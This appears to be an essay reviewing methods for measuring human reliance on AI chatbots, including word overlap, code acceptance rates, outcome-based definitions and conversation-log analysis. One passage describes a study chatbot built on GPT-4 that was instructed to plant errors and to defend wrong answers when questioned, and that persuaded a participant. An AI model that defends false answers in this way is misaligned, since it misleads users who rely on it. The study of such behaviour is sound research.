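A direct test would be to randomly assign people to an assistant that is wrong either 10% or 50% of the time, and give both groups the same wrong advice on a shared set of questions. If both groups accepted it about equally often, researchers could use plenty of planted errors to measure the gains from right and wrong advice separately, then weight them by the real assistant's accuracy. The woman gains nothing overall when half of the advice is wrong, but her separate gains of +30 points from right advice and −30 from wrong advice would correctly predict a gain of 24 points with the assistant that is right 90% of the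 time.

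## Applying the measures to open-ended conversations

The measures discussed so far are designed for tasks in which a person answers a question, an assistant suggests an answer, and a researcher can see whether the two match. But people often ask a chatbot for a letter, a computer program or advice about a job offer. Researchers may then have no answer to match and no agreed way to mark the result right or wrong. People also tend to consult the chatbot before producing anything of their own, so there is no first answer to compare with the chatbot's.

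Ibrahim and colleagues point out that someone may accept a language model's argument for option A and still choose option B. An agreement rate would show no reliance, although the argument may have changed how the person sees the choice. In a long conversation, the model's early remarks may also shape the person's later questions, so there is no single moment at which to compare the person's view with the model's advice.

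### One edited letter

Suppose a tenant wants his landlord to repair the heating. He types the facts into a chatbot, which drafts a ten-sentence, 200-word letter. He pastes the draft into a document, keeps six sentences (120 words), deletes the other four and writes 80 words himself. Of the 120 words he keeps, 40 repeat facts he typed in. One of the deleted sentences asked for lower rent until the heating works. He would not have thought of that, and he uses 30 of his 80 words to ask for it in his own way.

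| Measure | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Words that came from the chatbot | 120 of 200 | 60% |
| The same, without words from his own request | 80 of 200 | 40% |
| The same again, plus the idea he reworded | 110 of 200 | 55% |
| Sentences accepted | 6 of 10 | 60% |
| Drafts accepted | 1 of 1 | 100% |
| Rated quality | His opinion of the draft | Perhaps 6 out of 7 |

Some studies of writing with AI measure how much of the text came from the AI. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) defines "AI reliance" as the share of an essay's characters that the AI suggested. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) measures copied and paraphrased text separately and leaves out passages that match the user's own prompt.

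None of these is reliance in the strict sense, which depends on what the tenant would have written in his letter alone. If he would have written much the same six sentences, the chatbot saved him some typing but changed little. The request for lower rent may be the only part that matters to his landlord, yet it counts as his own work if reliance is measured by copied words.

A count of copied words can also exaggerate the chatbot's influence. *NIRVANA* (2026), a dataset of student essays written with ChatGPT, describes users who write an essay themselves, ask ChatGPT to proofread it, and replace their text with the revised version. Their measured share of the final essay falls to zero. The dataset therefore includes a second measure, the user's share of all additions and deletions. The tenant added 80 words and deleted 80, while the chatbot added 200, so his share by this measure is 160 of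 360, or 44%. This share reflects effort more than whose ideas are in the letter.

Ratings of advice are an even less direct measure of reliance. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people rated a language model's advice as more convincing than a human adviser's (5.01 versus 3.45 on average), but neither kind of advice changed what they did when their choices affected their rewards.

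### How much overlap occurs anyway

Two people who write about the same subject will share some words even if neither has seen the other's text. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, measured this baseline overlap. They asked 47 people to read a short story and complete two writing tasks, one with an AI suggestion and one without. They compared every response with the suggestion for that task, including responses from people who had never seen it.

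The study measured word overlap as the number of different words that two texts share, divided by the number of different words that appear in either. Overlap averaged 0.108 for people who saw the suggestion and 0.093 for people who did not. About 86% of the overlap would therefore have occurred without the suggestion, much as people often agree with an assistant before they see its advice. The difference between the two averages is only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.050).

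Word overlap suggested more reliance on the AI in the analytical task, but people's own accounts suggested more in the creative task. In the analytical task, the AI supplied a full answer, and overlap rose from 0.104 to 0.128. In the creative task, it supplied only key points and a structure, and overlap barely rose, from 0.082 to 0.087. Yet 22 of the 23 people who saw the creative suggestion reported using it, compared with 15 of the 24 who saw the analytical one. (The group sizes are derived from the published averages.) Key points contain little wording to copy, so overlap can stay low even when people build a whole text around them.

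Welzel and Vincent call what they measured "adoption" and reserve "over-reliance" for cases where adoption does harm. They didn't measure writing quality, so they can't say whether the suggestions made it better or worse.

### Accepted code

Programming tools that suggest code as people type make agreement easy to count, because the programmer accepts each suggestion with a keystroke or ignores it. But an accepted suggestion may be exactly what the programmer was about to write, in which case she agreed with the tool without relying on it. In *Grounded Copilot* (2022), a study of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, one programmer reported being more likely to trust a suggestion the closer it was to the code they already had in mind.

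Programmers can also rely on a suggestion without accepting it. *It's Weird That it Knows What I Want* (2023) describes novices who typed out Copilot's suggestion, often character for character, instead of pressing the key to accept it. Others accepted code and immediately deleted it, which a simple acceptance rate would count as reliance.

People sometimes accept a suggestion so they can look at it properly. *Reading Between the Lines* (2022) found that programmers accepted 34% of Copilot's suggestions on average, but 98% when they were putting off thinking about the suggestion until later and 12% when they were thinking about new code to write. Two programmers with the same acceptance rate may therefore keep very different amounts of the suggested code.

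### Judging reliance by its outcome

Ibrahim and colleagues propose three changes to how researchers measure reliance on language models. They would measure how much of the output people adopt, at levels from single words to whole topics, and track this over the conversation. They would look at what happens to the user afterwards, if necessary weeks later. They would also collect supporting evidence, such as whether people click on sources, ask follow-up questions or become more confident.

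The emphasis on what happens afterwards leads them to suggest new definitions:

- Appropriate reliance is relying on the model and achieving the desired outcome.
- Over-reliance is relying on the model and not achieving it.
- Under-reliance is not relying on the model and not achieving the outcome, when relying on it would have worked.

Only the definition of under-reliance considers what would have happened otherwise. By the other definitions, the tenant over-relied on the chatbot even if the landlord had no money and would have refused any request, and relied on the chatbot appropriately even if it invented a law and the landlord gave in without looking it up.

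One could add a matching condition, so that a person over-relies only if she would have succeeded without the model. That would handle the case of the landlord who has no money, but the result would still depend on the assistant's quality. The woman in the worked example changes 30 answers with each of her three assistants, and every change for the worse replaces an answer that would have been right, so the condition would exclude none of these changes.

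| Assistant's accuracy | Answers changed | Wrong as a result | Share of her reliance that is over-reliance | Uptake of wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 | 3 | 10% | 50% |
| 70% | 30 | 9 | 30% | 50% |
| 50% | 30 | 15 | 50% | 50% |

Under the outcome-based definition, she over-relies five times as often with the worst assistant as with the best, although she treats advice the same way with every assistant. (The shares equal the assistants' error rates only because of the figures in this example.) Her uptake of wrong advice stays at 50%, but a researcher can calculate it only by knowing how often the assistant could have misled her, which is rarely possible in an open-ended conversation.

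Outcomes are still worth looking at because users care about them, and for advice about a career or a relationship there may be no better standard. But a bad outcome doesn't show whether the person relied on the model too much. Ibrahim and colleagues also describe over-reliance as relying on models beyond their capabilities, which seems the better definition because it depends on what the model can usually do, not on hindsight.

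### Behaviour that accompanies accepted errors

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of over-reliance in how people work. They recruited 77 people from two universities and recorded their mouse and keyboard activity during three tasks. Participants ranked 15 items by their importance for survival in a desert or on the moon, summarised a 700-word article about sneezing, and planned a trip to Copenhagen. They had 15 minutes for each attempt.

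The chatbot, built on GPT-4, was designed to give bad rankings, make 11 errors about the article and 20 about Copenhagen, and defend its answers if challenged. For the article and the trip, the over-reliance score was the share of these errors that remained in the participant's final text. For the ranking task, which participants did once with the chatbot and once without, the score was how much worse they did with it, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. This ranking score is essentially the accuracy gain with its sign reversed.

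Planting the same errors for everyone prevents differences in the chatbot's quality from affecting the comparison, but summary length can still distort the scores. Someone who writes a short summary leaves out many details, and therefore many errors, without being more careful.

Liu and colleagues cut the recordings into segments of 10 to 60 seconds and used a neural network to group similar ones. This produced 154 groups, of which 54 passed their consistency tests. In 18 of the 54, over-reliance scores were significantly higher or lower than in the rest of the data. The researchers described five patterns.

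| Task | With high over-reliance | With low over-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Trip | Pasted long passages five or six times a minute, without editing | Pasted one to three times a minute, sometimes editing afterwards |
| Article and trip | No matching pattern | Read the task closely at the start |
| Ranking | Went back to the chatbot for each item | Read its answer, then ranked several items without going back |
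| Article | Scrolled quickly and pasted long passages | Made small edits at precise places |
| Ranking | Paused, questioned the chatbot, then accepted its answer | No matching pattern |

It is hard to say how strong these links are, because Liu and colleagues classify groups as significantly high or low but don't give a correlation between each pattern and the scores. Of the 54 groups, 18 passed a 5% significance test, whereas about three would pass by chance if none really differed. But the segments started one second apart, so neighbouring 60-second segments shared 59 seconds of activity, and every segment carried the participant's single score for the task. If the tests treated segments as independent, a few people could make a group look significant. Some patterns did come from very few people, such as the pause before questioning the chatbot, which came from nine.

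The link between copying and over-reliance also results partly from the scoring, because someone who pastes a paragraph with three planted errors and doesn't edit it has kept three errors. The link between reading the task first and over-reliance is more informative, because reading doesn't directly affect the score. But people who read first may have been more motivated or known more about the subject.

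The nine people who paused show that asking questions is not necessarily a sign of independence. Participants in that group asked things like "But there is no air on the moon?", so they had noticed a problem. But they asked the same chatbot that had made the error, and it had instructions to defend its answer. One participant reported that it "convinced me".

The conditions probably encouraged copying. Participants had little time and could not use a search engine for the article, and the researchers had told them to use the chatbot. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that time pressure could produce some of the same behaviour, and that they have too little data to build a model that predicts over-reliance.

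### What a conversation log contains

Unlike trust ratings, agreement rates and accuracy gains, logs of real conversations record what people asked, which claims they disputed and how their behaviour changed from one turn to the next. They also come from people pursuing their own goals.

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 489,283 chatbot answers, each with the user's next message, from 98,007 conversations. Some came from ShareChat, a collection of conversations that people had shared publicly, and the rest from WildChat, whose users had agreed to have their ChatGPT conversations recorded. A language model sorted the users' messages into four categories:

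- Checking: asking for evidence, reasons or confirmation, as in "What is your source?"
- Challenging: disputing the answer or offering a correction.
- Accepting: carrying on without visibly doing either.
- Not qualifying: the answer made no checkable claim, or the reply didn't engage with one.

Among the 368,644 qualifying messages, 28.7% checked or challenged the answer, a share Biswas and Lin call the scrutiny rate. They had one person review 650 of the labels, and that reviewer agreed with 89% of the "checking" labels, 92% of the "challenging" labels and 81% of the "accepting" labels. Nobody has tested whether a second reviewer would agree with the first. Since 71.3% of the messages were labeled "accepting", about 13.5% of all qualifying messages may have been wrongly given that label. Depending on what the mislabeled messages really were, the true scrutiny rate could be roughly 26% to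 42%.

Scrutiny rates also varied widely between conversations. Among those with at least five qualifying exchanges, the top tenth had rates above 70%. These high-scrutiny conversations were more common when people began by asking for technical help (14.0%) than when they began with a writing task (5.2%). Technical advice often fails visibly, which gives people a reason to object, while a writer can correct a draft without telling the chatbot. The difference therefore doesn't show that writers rely on chatbots more.

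People had few sources to inspect within the conversations. Nearly a third of the qualifying answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% included a web address. Some sources may have been visible on screen but not saved in the log.

The method also leaves out the last answer in a conversation, because no message follows it. If all 98,007 conversations ended with an answer from the chatbot, the study omits about one answer in six, as well as every conversation in which the user asked a single question and left. Those users may have acted on the answer at once, looked it up elsewhere or decided that it was useless. The log doesn't show which they did, although a researcher studying reliance would especially want to know.

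### Checking outside the chat

"Accepting" in this coding means only that the user's next message didn't question the answer. She may have already known that it was right, in which case she didn't rely on it. She may have ignored it and moved on to another question. Or she may have checked it somewhere else. Biswas and Lin couldn't see this because their data don't record clicks or browsing.

Some researchers record clicks on references. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) found that users rarely opened the references in chatbot answers. ChatGPT had the highest rate, at about 12%, although people were mostly satisfied with the answers from all the chatbots. These low rates may not mean that hardly anyone checks the answers.

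But people can check an answer without using the chatbot's own links. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six difficult factual questions and a chatbot that was right on half of them. A browser extension recorded every page they visited. Excluding other AI tools, the chatbot had linked to only 1% of those pages. A researcher who tracked only clicks on its links would have missed almost all the rest. The share of linked pages may be higher in ordinary use, because the experiment put a web-search button beside the chatbot.

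Yazan and colleagues found that some participants checked the answers regardless of the question, while others never did. Whether people checked depended more on their existing attitudes, such as their trust in chatbots, than on the answer itself. Those who checked with other AI tools tended to be more accurate, but those who used ordinary websites did not. Even a complete count of checks therefore can't show how well people tell good answers from bad ones.

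Tracking web pages also misses checks that happen away from the browser. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) examined 9,830 conversations with its chatbot Claude. When Claude produced something like code or a document, users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts in the conversation and 3.1 points less likely to question its reasoning. Anthropic suggests that polished work may discourage questions, and that people may also be testing it elsewhere. A programmer who runs the code checks it more thoroughly than one who asks "Are you sure?", but only the question appears in the conversation.
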